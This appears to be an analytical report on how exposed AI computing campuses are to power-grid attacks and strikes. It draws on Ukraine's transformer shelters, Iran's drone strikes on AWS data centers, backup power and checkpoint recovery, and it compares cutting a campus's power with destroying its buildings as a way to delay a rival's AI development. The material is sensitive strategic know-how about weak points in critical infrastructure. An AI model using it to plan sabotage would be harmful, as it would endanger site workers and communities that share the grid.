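The third level, meant to protect against missiles, has mostly been a failure so far. The Restoration Agency signed 22 contracts worth UAH 98.3 billion ($2.3 billion). The United States supplied 20,000 tonnes of reinforcing steel, but Ukraine's partners would not pay for construction until someone had tested the design. Work at most sites stopped in summer 2024. That September Shmyhal, then prime minister, said the government was negotiating to mothball all but the one or two projects closest to completion.

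By October 2025 the agency had not finished any of them, and the parliamentary commission saw no justification for completing the work. Sukhomlyn put them at 10–56% complete in late 2025, while Zaichenko said in April 2026 that the most advanced had reached 80%, though the two figures may measure different things. The agency's accounts show that it spent at least UAH 16 billion ($380 million) on third-level work in 2023 and 2025, more than half of its spending on Ukrenergo's substations in 2023–25.

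Kharchenko thought the idea was a mistake. He said in October 2025 that protecting a substation this way costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside, and that Ukraine would do better to buy spares and plan for losses. He was probably right about Ukraine in 2023. At Ukrenergo's prices, the UAH 98.3 billion in contracts for 22 substations would have paid for about 800 second-level shelters, several times the number of large transformers the company owns. Most of those transformers had no concrete around them at the time.

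Ukrenergo has since returned to the idea on a smaller scale. In early 2026 Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* reported that the company had secured one substation in an underground bunker and was working on a second, each costing tens of millions of dollars. But in April Zaichenko, the source for that report, told LB.ua that Ukrenergo had buried one building at a substation, where most missiles could no longer reach it, and that burying an entire large substation remained extremely difficult. The two reports probably describe the same project, in which case no large substation was fully underground.

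The Zaporizhzhia company's plans support that reading. In September 2026 the company described the two substations it was building as the first underground ones in Ukraine, according to Interfax-Ukraine. They belong to the regional distribution network and are a pilot project involving the energy ministry. Fedorov had planned to finish construction in October. According to DSnews, work was still under way on 28 October, and the region had spent almost UAH 4 billion over 18 months on protection of all kinds.

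Shmyhal defends concrete shelters and burial on grounds of cost. A Patriot missile costs about $3 million, he said in January 2026, more than a second-level shelter, and stopping one ballistic missile can take several Patriots. His claim that the shelters cost less is clearly true of the $1.5 million ones at regional substations and barely true of Ukrenergo's, but it is false for those the Restoration Agency built at large substations. Second-level shelters and Patriots also do different jobs, since the shelters stop drones and Ukraine tries not to use Patriots against drones. Only a third-level or underground structure could replace a Patriot, and those cost far more than $3 million.

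The case for burying a few of the most important sites is stronger now than in 2023. Most large transformers already have second-level shelters, and in October 2026 over 90% of Russia's ballistic missiles got through. But no public evidence yet shows how an underground substation performs under attack, and Ukraine has not shown that it can finish one on time.

### The cost for an AI campus

Ukraine had to choose between shelters, spares and repairs on a wartime budget, but the same structures would be a minor expense for an AI campus. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $40 billion, including its chips, and has ten large transformers. Sheltering all ten would cost about $29 million at Ukrenergo's average price, or 0.07% of the total, and about $120 million at the highest price the Restoration Agency paid, or 0.3%. A third-level structure at the average contract price would cost $106 million,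 also about 0.3%. Building costs in the United States or China would differ, but even a fivefold increase would keep each of these below 2%. A new campus could also build its shelters before connecting to the grid, which would avoid switching off equipment during construction.

Whether the protection is worth the money depends on how likely an attack is. If the $40 billion campus lasts five years, it costs about $22 million a day. If an attack were certain, ten second-level shelters would pay for themselves by saving a day and a half of work, and a third-level structure by saving five days. If the chance of an attack over those five years were 1%, the shelters would have to save about 130 days of work in an attack, and the third-level structure about 480. At that risk, the owner could justify the shelters if losing the transformers would otherwise stop the campus for months. A third-level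 structure would be hard to justify unless a government put its own value on keeping the campus running.

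## What an AI campus does when grid power fails

An AI campus that loses grid power runs on batteries for seconds or minutes. If it has backup generators, they can then power it for hours or days. After that it has to shut down unless it has its own power plant or the grid has recovered. Many AI campuses cannot keep every chip running this way during an outage, because their owners have chosen not to pay for that much backup.

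### From batteries to shutdown

The batteries belong to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over within milliseconds so that the computers keep running. A UPS usually lasts only a few minutes at full load. It mainly covers the minute or so until diesel generators start. Conventional data centers commonly store enough diesel for one to three days and depend on deliveries in a longer outage.

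Diesel suits an ordinary data center much better than an AI campus. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity, or about four kilowatt-hours. A 20-megawatt data center would burn about 120,000 liters a day, or four truckloads of 30,000 liters. A one-gigawatt campus would burn about six million liters a day, or 200 truckloads. At a dollar a liter, that fuel would cost $6 million a day, well below the $22 million a day that a $40 billion campus costs its owner. Delivering the fuel would be harder than paying for it, especially if hospitals and water utilities need the same fuel.

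In a shortage, the US government may want data centers to use their generators even if their grid connections still work. Before a winter storm in January 2026, the energy secretary said the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup capacity, according to Bloomberg's *US Calls on Data Centers to Prepare Backup Power Ahead of Storm* (2026). His department then authorized PJM, the largest US grid operator, to make data centers run their generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts. Bloomberg's *Diesel Poised to Rise as Grids Look for Data Center Backup Power* (2026) reported that running the generators could raise fuel prices. PJM received similar authority in May, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026). A Texas law lets the state's grid operator disconnect customers larger than 75 megawatts when the grid is under stress,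 according to Michael Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis from the market research firm Cleanview.

An operator without enough backup power for the whole site has to choose what to keep running. Fire protection and access control come first, and they need little power. dev.ua's *De Novo completely eliminates external interference* reports that these systems kept working on their own batteries when a Ukrainian data center lost power in April 2025. Storage and networking would normally come next, because they hold the saved work and connect the site to its users. The AI chips use most of the electricity, so turning them off makes the remaining supply last much longer. If some chips can stay on, the operator would probably choose the ones serving users over the ones training new models.

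### Why training sites often have less backup

Thomas explains that developers accept less reliable power for training because an interrupted run can resume from a checkpoint. The interruption is still costly, but when a model that serves customers goes down, they lose the product until it comes back.

Microsoft has gone further at one of its AI sites, which it chose for its resilient grid supply. The site has no on-site generation or UPS for its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Microsoft says it can reach 99.99% availability there for the price of 99.9%. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a clear trend toward less redundancy in the designs of all the large developers.

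In peacetime, it makes financial sense not to buy a gigawatt of backup generators. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, or roughly six hours without power a year. For the $40 billion campus, six hours of lost work is worth about $5.6 million. The generators would almost certainly cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the owner would need many years of ordinary outages to recover the expense.

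But the 99.93% figure applies to a grid that isn't under attack. During Ukraine's long winter outages, a campus without backup would have lost far more than six hours a year, and chips without a UPS would have stopped at each outage and lost any unsaved work.

### What an interruption costs

Thousands of chips train a large model together and exchange results at every step, so a fault in one chip can stop the whole run. A power failure erases the chips' working memory, but it normally doesn't damage the chips or the checkpoints already in storage.

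If failures come at random, the work a training run has to repeat averages half the interval between checkpoints. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives measurements from a South Korean project that trained a model on 504 GPUs in late 2025. During the main phase, the median interval between checkpoints was 2.23 hours. Across 23 abnormal stops, the project lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, close to half that interval (1.1 hours). Loading the checkpoint and the training data took another 33 minutes on average.

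The run was usually down for longer than that. Median downtime was 3.3 hours when staff restarted the run and 1.9 hours when software restarted it automatically, though the 1.9-hour figure is based on only four cases. The longest manual recovery took 53 hours. Lablup attributes the long delays to slow staff responses to failures at night or on weekends.

Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save briefly pauses the training. A standard formula balances the two costs:

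T = √(2δM)

Here T is the best interval between checkpoints, δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. On the Korean cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and failures came every 56.2 hours, so the best interval was about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the operators used. If they had expected to lose power every six hours, the best interval would have been about 15 minutes, and saving would have taken only 2% of the time. A campus that knew it might lose power could therefore limit the work it had to repeat. With a few minutes of battery power, it could save a final checkpoint and repeat almost nothing.

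A failure on a larger cluster wastes more chip-hours and money, but the cluster can still repeat the lost work in minutes. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, one failure during the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs meant repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average, according to *Checkmate* (2025), which takes a cluster that size about 15 minutes. Meta reported 419 failures, which *Checkmate* estimates wasted up to $15 million, or about $36,000 each.

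Developers with very large clusters also restart their runs often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports that a Meta cluster with 100,000 GPUs has a fault about every 18 minutes and that restarting the whole run takes up to 10 minutes. That would leave only 44% of the time for training. The paper's method restarts just the affected part, which raises the share to 80%. The software for recovering from an interruption is therefore in constant use and would already have been tested in practice before a blackout.

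These restart times are still too short for a blackout, because they follow hardware and software faults at sites that had power. Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs. None is a loss of site power, though seven have no known cause. After a blackout, crews would have to restore the cooling, network and storage before the chips, and replace any parts that failed when switched back on. No public measurement seems to exist of how long this takes at a gigawatt campus, but several hours to a day is a reasonable guess.

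Repeated blackouts would set training back by much more than their total length. If a campus alternated between four hours with power and four without, and each restart took two hours, it would train for only a quarter of the time. If it saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours, it would lose power before reaching the next one and make no progress. It could avoid this by saving just before each cut, which is easy when the grid operator publishes a schedule and much harder with emergency cuts.

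Users lose service as soon as the chips running a model stop, unless another site takes over. That site needs a copy of the model, which is easy to arrange, and enough spare chips to run it, which few developers are likely to have while computing is scarce. Developers without enough spare chips might have to slow the service or limit how much each customer can use.

Estimates of the lost revenue vary widely. Thomas says AI data centers can earn $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, or about $30 million a day. Holbrook and colleagues say selling access to models can bring in $100 billion, or about $270 million a day. The lower figure is close to what a cloud company earns by renting out computing, and the higher one is what an AI developer might earn by selling a model's output under very favorable conditions. A rival government trying to slow AI development would probably care more about the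 training and research the campus couldn't do than about the lost revenue.

### How Ukrainian data centers got through the blackouts

One of the clearest accounts from an operator comes from the Ukrainian cloud provider De Novo, which said in April 2025 that it had run without stopping for more than 5,000 days, according to dev.ua. If so, it kept working through the grid collapse of November 2022, the long rationing that followed and the blackouts of summer 2024. De Novo gave the figure while explaining a failure to its customers, so it had reason to emphasize its record. It did not say how many hours it had spent on generators.

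A faulty switching system, not a Russian attack, caused the failure. It cut the data center off from both its batteries and its diesel generators on 26 April 2025, while the company was upgrading its UPS, according to the Kyiv Independent. Power was out for only 14 minutes, but the company's cloud, which failed at 8:03 a.m., did not recover until about 9:45, and some customers' systems were not back until about 1 p.m. The Record reports that full restoration took nearly six hours. While systems were down, Ukrainians lost access to the government's Diia app, some banking services and contactless payments.

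De Novo's recovery took about 20 times as long as its power cut. The ratio may differ for an AI campus, which has far more equipment to restart but runs a few large jobs instead of hundreds of customers' separate systems. De Novo's failure also shows that generators with fuel can't power the computers if the equipment connecting them doesn't work.

De Novo is only one company, and operators whose backup failed during the attacks have less reason to publish their records. But generators became normal across Ukrainian business. A baker told the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that it was impossible to imagine a Ukrainian business without one, and that hers burned about $16 of fuel an hour.

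Ukraine's generators could keep running because fuel kept arriving. OSW's *Racing against the next winter* (2026) finds that Russian attacks did not disrupt gasoline and diesel deliveries in the winter of 2025–26, because Ukraine bought its fuel from many places. A country that an enemy could blockade, or that relied on a few suppliers, might not be able to count on steady deliveries. The amount of fuel needed also depends on the size of the site. A 20-megawatt data center needs four truckloads a day, while a one-gigawatt AI campus would need 200.

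Mobile phone companies had a harder problem than data centers because a network needs power at thousands of antenna sites. Ukrainian operators fitted many of these sites with larger batteries and moved portable generators to the most important ones, but coverage still got worse in long outages.

Some Ukrainian organizations moved their data abroad instead. Around the time of the invasion, Ukraine loosened its rules so that government bodies and banks could use cloud companies abroad. This protected the data and kept some services running however long the blackouts lasted, but it did not remove the physical risk. After drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, De Novo's chief executive, Ageyev (2026), wrote in *Drone Attack on AWS Data Centers. Why Cloud Architecture Matters* that it is "magical thinking" to believe that cloud services exist beyond the reach of war. He has a commercial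 interest in this argument because he sells a Ukrainian alternative to the big foreign clouds, but he is right that they run in buildings that someone can attack.

An AI developer could move its data abroad as easily as a bank could. Each checkpoint of the Korean model took up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive and would take less than 20 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Resuming work would be harder for the developer than for the bank. A bank can run its essential systems on a modest number of rented servers, but a developer that lost a gigawatt campus would need close to another gigawatt of chips to train at the same speed.

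### Plans for on-site power plants, and the plants that exist

A campus with its own power plant depends much less on the grid, and developers have announced many such plants. In mid-2026 Thomas found 59 American data centers that together planned about 90 gigawatts of on-site generation, often called behind-the-meter generation because it is on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Only about two gigawatts were operating, three quarters of which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. Another 36% of the planned 90 gigawatts had permits. Most of the rest existed only as announcements or early plans.

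BloombergNEF, an energy research company, had found much the same pattern worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November it was tracking 181 gigawatts of proposed gas-fired capacity, though EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* notes that this is not a forecast of what developers will build. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports Cleanview's newer figures.

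| Count | Date in 2026 | Area | Operating (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Total planned or announced (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, in Bloomberg | March | World | 2 | about 7.5 | 114 |
| Cleanview, in Thomas | Mid-year | United States | 2.0 | 1.1 | about 90 |
| Cleanview, in Newsroom America | Autumn | United States | 4.9 | 15.8 | over 115 |
| BloombergNEF, in EconoTimes | November | World | – | – | 181 |

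The table probably overstates the growth in construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, from October, says that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which would put each at about four gigawatts. The 15.8 gigawatts may include power plants that crews have not started building at data centers already under construction. In mid-2026, Thomas counted only 1.1 gigawatts of power plants under construction, but about 7.8 gigawatts planned at data centers that were being built.

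Part of the gap between planned and built power plants exists because the plans are recent. Developers announced 92% of the capacity in Thomas's count in 2025 or later. Money is another obstacle. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a power plant for one gigawatt of computing at about $5 billion. Lenders want a committed customer before they lend, customers want a credible schedule before they commit, and the developer can't offer that schedule without money for equipment deposits.

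Developers also need permits, fuel and equipment. In the United States, a gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year usually needs a much longer review. Even a fairly clean plant reaches that level at about 260 megawatts, far less than a large campus needs. The main turbine manufacturers have sold out past 2030, so developers have turned to smaller engines and fuel cells. The pipeline for one planned campus still had no approved route when it missed its deadline in August 2026. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) also reports local opposition and doubts about reliability.

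Permits alone are weak evidence that anyone will build a plant. In Texas, where the governor paused permits for almost two months in autumn 2026, developers have permits for 24 gigawatts of on-site gas generation. Only about three gigawatts are operating or under construction, and the rest is waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. One applicant's standard permit for a 560-megawatt plant cost only $900.

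Firm equipment orders are better evidence, though some buyers have ordered turbines without a site for them. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers. They expect about three gigawatts of American computing capacity to run on such power by the end of 2026. On-site generation will probably grow quickly, but for now it supplies only a small share of AI computing.

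### A fuel supply in place of the grid

Most of the planned plants burn natural gas, so a campus that leaves the grid depends on a gas supply instead. One contract provides 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 megawatts of engines (Holbrook et al.). At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus would need 200 million cubic feet, or 5.7 million cubic meters, every day. Campuses receive the gas by pipeline because storing that much is difficult. Even liquefied to roughly 1/600 of its volume, a day's supply would fill about four Olympic swimming pools.

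A campus's gas contract may guarantee delivery, or it may let the pipeline company cut off supply when gas is short. An operator can prepare for a gas failure by arranging independent supplies, storing liquefied gas or buying engines that can also burn another fuel. Each adds cost and time, and developers are building these plants mainly to get power sooner, because a new data center in parts of Virginia can wait seven years for a grid connection. Surviving an attack was probably not a major consideration in most designs.

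A gas supply can fail too, as Ukraine found when Russia struck its gas production in 2025. The United States produces far more gas from many more places, so a national shortage on that scale is much less likely there, though a local interruption is more plausible.

A campus running without the grid also has to keep its power supply stable by itself. Its average demand is steady, but training makes demand fluctuate from moment to moment. At one early site, the swings reached 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which strained the turbines and led the owner to install large batteries. Such batteries can also cover a short interruption. One planned 350-megawatt gas plant will have batteries that can deliver almost its full output for two hours.

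Even so, islanded power is often less reliable than the grid is in peacetime. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects planning for 99% or 99.9% availability in island mode, which means nearly four days or about nine hours of outages a year. Owners who accept this have decided that getting power years earlier outweighs the outages.

### Grid-fed, mixed and islanded campuses

How much a blackout would interrupt a campus depends mainly on how the campus gets its power. The table groups the arrangements Holbrook and colleagues describe and separates grid-fed campuses by how much backup they have.

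| Type of campus | What happens when the grid fails | What the campus then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-fed, no generators for the chips | Computing stops at once or within minutes | Restoration of the grid |
| Grid-fed, with full backup | Computing continues for hours or days | Stored diesel and deliveries |
| Mixed | Computing continues as far as the campus's own plant can supply it | Gas, and a safe switch to islanded operation |
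| Islanded | Computing continues | Gas, and the reliability of its own plant |

Mixed campuses vary the most. A campus that needs 1,000 megawatts and has a 250-megawatt plant could keep at most a quarter of its computing running without the grid. With a 1,200-megawatt plant, it could keep all of its computing running if it disconnected cleanly. When a grid collapses, the campus has to separate and match its own supply to its demand within seconds, or its generators will shut down too. This also applies to campuses that only sell surplus power to the grid, because a disturbance can still reach them through the connection.

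Most American AI campuses are still grid-fed, judging by how little on-site generation is operating. Thomas's 90 gigawatts made up more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity, so the mixed and islanded share will grow if even part of it gets built. Many of these campuses will change type, because their developers want to start on their own power and connect to the grid later. A campus that keeps its original plant as backup will be much harder to black out than a grid-fed or islanded one, because both the grid and the gas supply would have to fail. Some owners may instead sell the generators or move them to the next site.

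There seems to be no comparable public count for China. BloombergNEF attributes 165 of its 181 gigawatts to the United States, which leaves 16 for all other countries combined. That suggests Chinese campuses mostly rely on the grid, which would make sense because China has been adding power plants and transmission lines quickly, so its developers have less need to avoid the wait for a grid connection. But the count covers only gas and may miss unannounced Chinese projects. It also leaves out backup generators, so it can't show how long a Chinese campus would keep working in a blackout.

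## Cutting the power compared with striking the buildings

An attacker could stop a grid-fed campus that has no generators by cutting off its electricity, without damaging any computers. Destroying the buildings would also stop it, but would be much more expensive for both sides. The choice depends mainly on how soon the campus would be running again after each kind of attack.

### The case for cutting the power

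A power cut leaves the chips intact, so the attacker can offer to let crews repair the supply undisturbed in return for a halt to the project. The owner would then get back a working campus. An attacker that has destroyed the buildings has little left to offer. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off a dangerous project until states can reach an agreement, and a reversible attack suits that purpose. The threat may also be more believable, since a government that would never bomb a rival's computers might still be willing to cut their power.

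Cutting the power can harm fewer people on site than striking the buildings, because many substations run without permanent staff, while a large campus has technicians and guards at all hours. This advantage applies only when the equipment serves the campus alone, since a wider blackout would also affect homes and hospitals.

The campus is also easier to isolate than a city. Many Ukrainian consumers got power back within hours of a strike because they had another route to the grid. A campus with a dedicated connection may have no other route, and few neighboring lines could carry hundreds of extra megawatts. The buildings usually share one power supply, so the attacker doesn't have to disable them one by one.

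Large transformers make this weakness more serious. Ukraine's grid could do without a wrecked transformer for a year because power flowed around it. If a campus loses the transformers that connect it to the grid, power can't be rerouted around them, and a new one takes two to four years to arrive. A campus with no spares, no second connection and no power plant of its own could in theory be without power for longer than it would take to rebuild its halls.

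American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) ranks power disruption, physical attack and cyberattack as the most acute threats to AI data centers, and warns that saboteurs could halt a site by attacking the water and energy facilities that supply it. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars point out that an enemy can target the local power, water and data links a data center needs.

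### The case against

Supplies that are easy to interrupt may also be quick to restore. The owner's crews can reverse a power cut without the attacker's consent, so the attacker's bargaining position weakens with every day of repairs. To keep that position, the attacker would have to strike again each time crews finished. The second strike would be harder than the first because the defender would be expecting it.

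The long wait for a new transformer matters only if no suitable spare exists. Judging by Ukrenergo's installation times, a campus with a usable spare might have power again in a few days to a few months. If the transformers had shelters around them, an attacker could also no longer count on cheap drones to destroy them.

A developer can avoid depending on a single grid connection by paying for a second one from another part of the network, which would cost little compared with the computers. A single campus has fewer routes for power than a country, but its supply is also much easier to restore. Ukraine's repair crews had to cover thousands of sites, while a government that considered one campus vital could send its best crews there, build a temporary line and take a matching transformer from a less important site.

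Many campuses would keep some of their chips running until the power came back, on diesel for hours or days or on their own gas plants for as long as gas kept arriving. An owner who expected a long outage could also rent generators or, as a last resort, move the chips to another site.

Moving the chips would be slow, because empty halls with enough electricity are scarce. The American Security Project calls limited power supply the biggest constraint on building data centers, and reports an estimate that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Still, an owner losing millions of dollars a day would not leave working chips idle for three years while waiting for a transformer. The time needed to move the chips is therefore a rough upper limit on how long a power cut can keep them idle.

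Cutting the power might destroy some chips, which weakens the claim that it is reversible. The American Security Project notes that a cooling failure can damage or even destroy hardware. If the whole site loses power at once, the chips stop producing heat, so most would probably survive. The risk is greater if batteries or generators keep the chips running while the cooling fails.

### A worked example

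The figures in this example are invented and do not describe any real site. A simple version of the campus-day calculation leaves out restarts and repeated work:

lost campus-days = outage after backup × share of load not met on site

Suppose the grid supply is out for 14 days after the backup runs out, and the campus's own power plant can meet 30% of its load. The campus loses 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 campus-days, or 2.7% of a year's work. If an attack instead destroys buildings that take 18 months to replace, and nothing runs until then, the campus loses about 548 campus-days, or 56 times as much.

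The next table shows the loss in campus-days for other outages and other shares of unmet load.

| Outage after backup | 100% not met on site | 70% not met | 30% not met | 10% not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 14 days | 14 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 60 | 42 | 18 | 6 |
| 180 days | 180 | 126 | 54 | 18 |
| 2 years | 730 | 511 | 219 | 73 |

Doubling either the length of the outage or the unmet share of the load doubles the loss, but the length matters more because it is far more uncertain. It could be anything from hours to years, and it changes the loss by a factor of more than 240 between the top and bottom rows of the table. The unmet share changes the loss only tenfold between the outer columns. But a campus that can meet its whole load on site loses almost nothing, however long the grid is down.

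Diesel makes a large difference only in short outages. Two days of full backup would prevent two thirds of the loss from a three-day grid failure, but only about 1% of the loss from a six-month one.

A campus with 70% of its load unmet would have to go without grid power for 783 days, or just over two years, to lose as much as it would if its buildings were destroyed. That is possible if the campus has to order new transformers and can't find a workaround, but very unlikely if it has a spare in storage. With the same share of its load unmet, the campus would reach Delaney's six-month threshold, or about 180 campus-days, after 257 days.

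An attacker could also try to reach the threshold with repeated short outages. Each outage would contribute 9.8 campus-days, so the attacker would need 19 successful attacks, each coming just as crews restored power after the previous one. The campaign would last almost nine months.

A small chance of a very long outage can matter more than a likely short one. Suppose crews have a 90% chance of restoring power within 14 days and a 10% chance of finding that no spare fits, which would leave the campus waiting two years. The average outage is then 86 days and the average loss is 60 campus-days. About 85% of that loss comes from the two-year wait. A set of matching spares that removed the risk of that wait would cut the average loss to 9.8 campus-days. Spares are therefore probably worth more to the owner than extra diesel, even though diesel would be useful in far more outages.

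The figure of 548 campus-days is also an extreme, because it assumes that the attack destroys the whole campus. If an attack on a large campus ruined one of ten equal halls and the others kept working, the loss over 18 months would be about 55 campus-days, the same as from a 78-day power cut with 70% of the load unmet. An attacker that could reach only a small part of a campus might do better by cutting the power, provided the outage lasted for months.

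### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

The most direct evidence on strikes against data center buildings comes from the Persian Gulf. On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing company, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

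AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to keep the region working. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because two UAE zones went down at once. Several large banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions.

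At first the outage looked largely like a power failure. AWS said that objects had struck one UAE site and started a fire, and that the fire department had shut off the building's power and generators, 404 Media reported. AWS blamed a "localised power issue" for the second zone's failure and expected recovery within hours, according to MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*. It gave a similar explanation for the Bahrain zone, which went offline without a direct hit, according to The Stack.

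JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*, a repost of a Business Insider story, describes an internal Amazon document that supports this account of the first days. The document reported major structural damage at one site, with up to four centimeters of water inside and 14 cloud server racks and five other racks offline. Air-handling equipment had also stopped, partly from power outages and partly from mechanical failures. Nineteen racks are a small part of a large data center, so lost power, cooling and access probably stopped many more servers than the explosion did. On the evening of 2 March, AWS estimated that it would need at least another day to fully restore power and connectivity.

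The disruption lasted for months, which a power failure doesn't explain. By early March AWS was warning that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April it expected the UAE restoration to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September it said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that a second Bahrain zone had failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

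In September, AWS was still working on the other two zones in the UAE and replacing damaged infrastructure, though some headlines, such as Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026), could suggest that it had given up on the country. AWS had no date for restoring services in the UAE or Bahrain and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. On 26 October, 239 days after the first strikes, it had still not fully restored its services, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

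Later attacks make it harder to estimate how long recovery from the first would have taken. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported that the claim could not be independently verified, though Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* later treated the missile strike as fact. AWS may also have delayed installing expensive servers where Iran might hit them again.

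Lost power probably explains much of the outage in the first days, while structural damage, water and continued fighting explain most of it in the months since. AWS has not said how many servers it lost, so the effects of these causes can't be separated more exactly. One advantage of striking a building is that it can also disable the backup power. Here, the fire led the authorities to switch off the generators, which would have kept the servers running through a grid failure.

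These were cloud sites, not AI campuses. Most AWS customers moved their work to other regions, using backups or data that they could still reach. An AI developer could move its checkpoints just as easily, but not its computing. In a similar strike, a developer would therefore probably lose less data than those customers did, but more computing work. But two or three drones would damage a smaller share of a gigawatt campus than of an ordinary data center.

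The UAE is considering changes that would make its future sites harder to destroy. It may spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, EnterpriseAM reports, and officials have hinted at building data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware. Five one-gigawatt sites would be harder to black out by attacking their local power connections, but a national shortage could still cut power to all of them if they shared a grid.

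### How long destroyed chips would delay a project

Even destroying the computers delays an AI project only until the developer replaces them. One quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese AI computing estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. It first estimates how much computing a developer would need to train an AI that reaches a milestone such as superintelligence. It then removes part of a country's computing on the date of the attack and calculates how much later the country would reach the milestone.

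The model counts "effective" computing, which combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method halves the computing needed to train an AI system, the same chips count for twice as much. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing for experiments, so an attack slows progress both by reducing the available computing and by delaying better algorithms.

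Destroying a country's largest data centers has little lasting effect, even if the attack eliminates 90% of the country's computing, because so many new chips arrive every year that they soon make up for the loss. For example, if a country's computing doubles every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, new deliveries restore the previous level in about 11 months. After three years, the country has only 11% less computing than it would have had without the attack.

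In the model, attacks on chip production cause a peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if they come before developers have installed most of the chips they need. Attacking both the data centers and the factories keeps the delay large until a later date. The most effective option is to keep attacking, destroying 90% of existing computing at the start and then 90% of what the defender adds each month.

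The defender can recover much of the loss by concentrating the computing that survives. The model assumes that a government takes nine tenths of its companies' surviving computing and gives it to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading developer could have more computing for research than before the attack.

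The estimate depends heavily on how the defender behaves. In the model, the government and companies keep paying for new data centers on the original schedule. Private investors might not, which would lengthen the delay. The model also has AI speeding up AI research so much that algorithms improve very quickly shortly before superintelligence, which shortens the delay from a late attack. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused at most three years of delay in every scenario, and a serious attack would involve dozens of targets.

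These results all assume that the chips are destroyed. A power cut only idles them, so the country returns to its original path once the electricity is back, except for the work it missed. If computing limits the project, the delay should be no longer than the outage plus the time to restart and redo lost work. A 60-day blackout at every campus in a country would delay its AI development by about 60 days. The same blackout at one of ten equal campuses would cause a delay equivalent to about six days.

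In the model's weakest attack, permanently destroying most of a country's data centers has little effect on the date of superintelligence, so turning off the same sites for a few weeks would have even less. A blackout would have to last many months at many sites to resemble the model's most effective scenario, and its effect would end when the attacks stopped.

A blackout could even help the defender by prompting it to concentrate its computing power. An alarmed government might give the leading developer other companies' chips and let it keep them after the power came back. The developer would then have those chips as well as its old campus. An attacker who meant a short blackout as a warning would have to consider whether the other side would negotiate or race faster.

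### Where the Ukrainian comparison fails

The case against cutting the power depends largely on how often Ukraine restored supply without waiting for new transformers. But an AI campus in the United States or China would differ from Ukraine's grid in ways that could make a blackout shorter or longer.

| Difference | Why a campus blackout could be shorter | Why it could be longer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | A rival on another continent would find repeated strikes much harder than Russia does | Covert sabotage and cyberattacks don't depend on the range of a missile |
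| Air defense | A government can concentrate its defenses around one site | A commercial campus may have no air defense when the first attack comes |
| Grid design | The campus may have its own power plant or a second connection | Ukraine's grid has far more capacity than the country now uses, and a campus connection may have little to spare |
| Equipment standards | The owner can choose one type of transformer and store spares | A spare from another utility or country may not fit |
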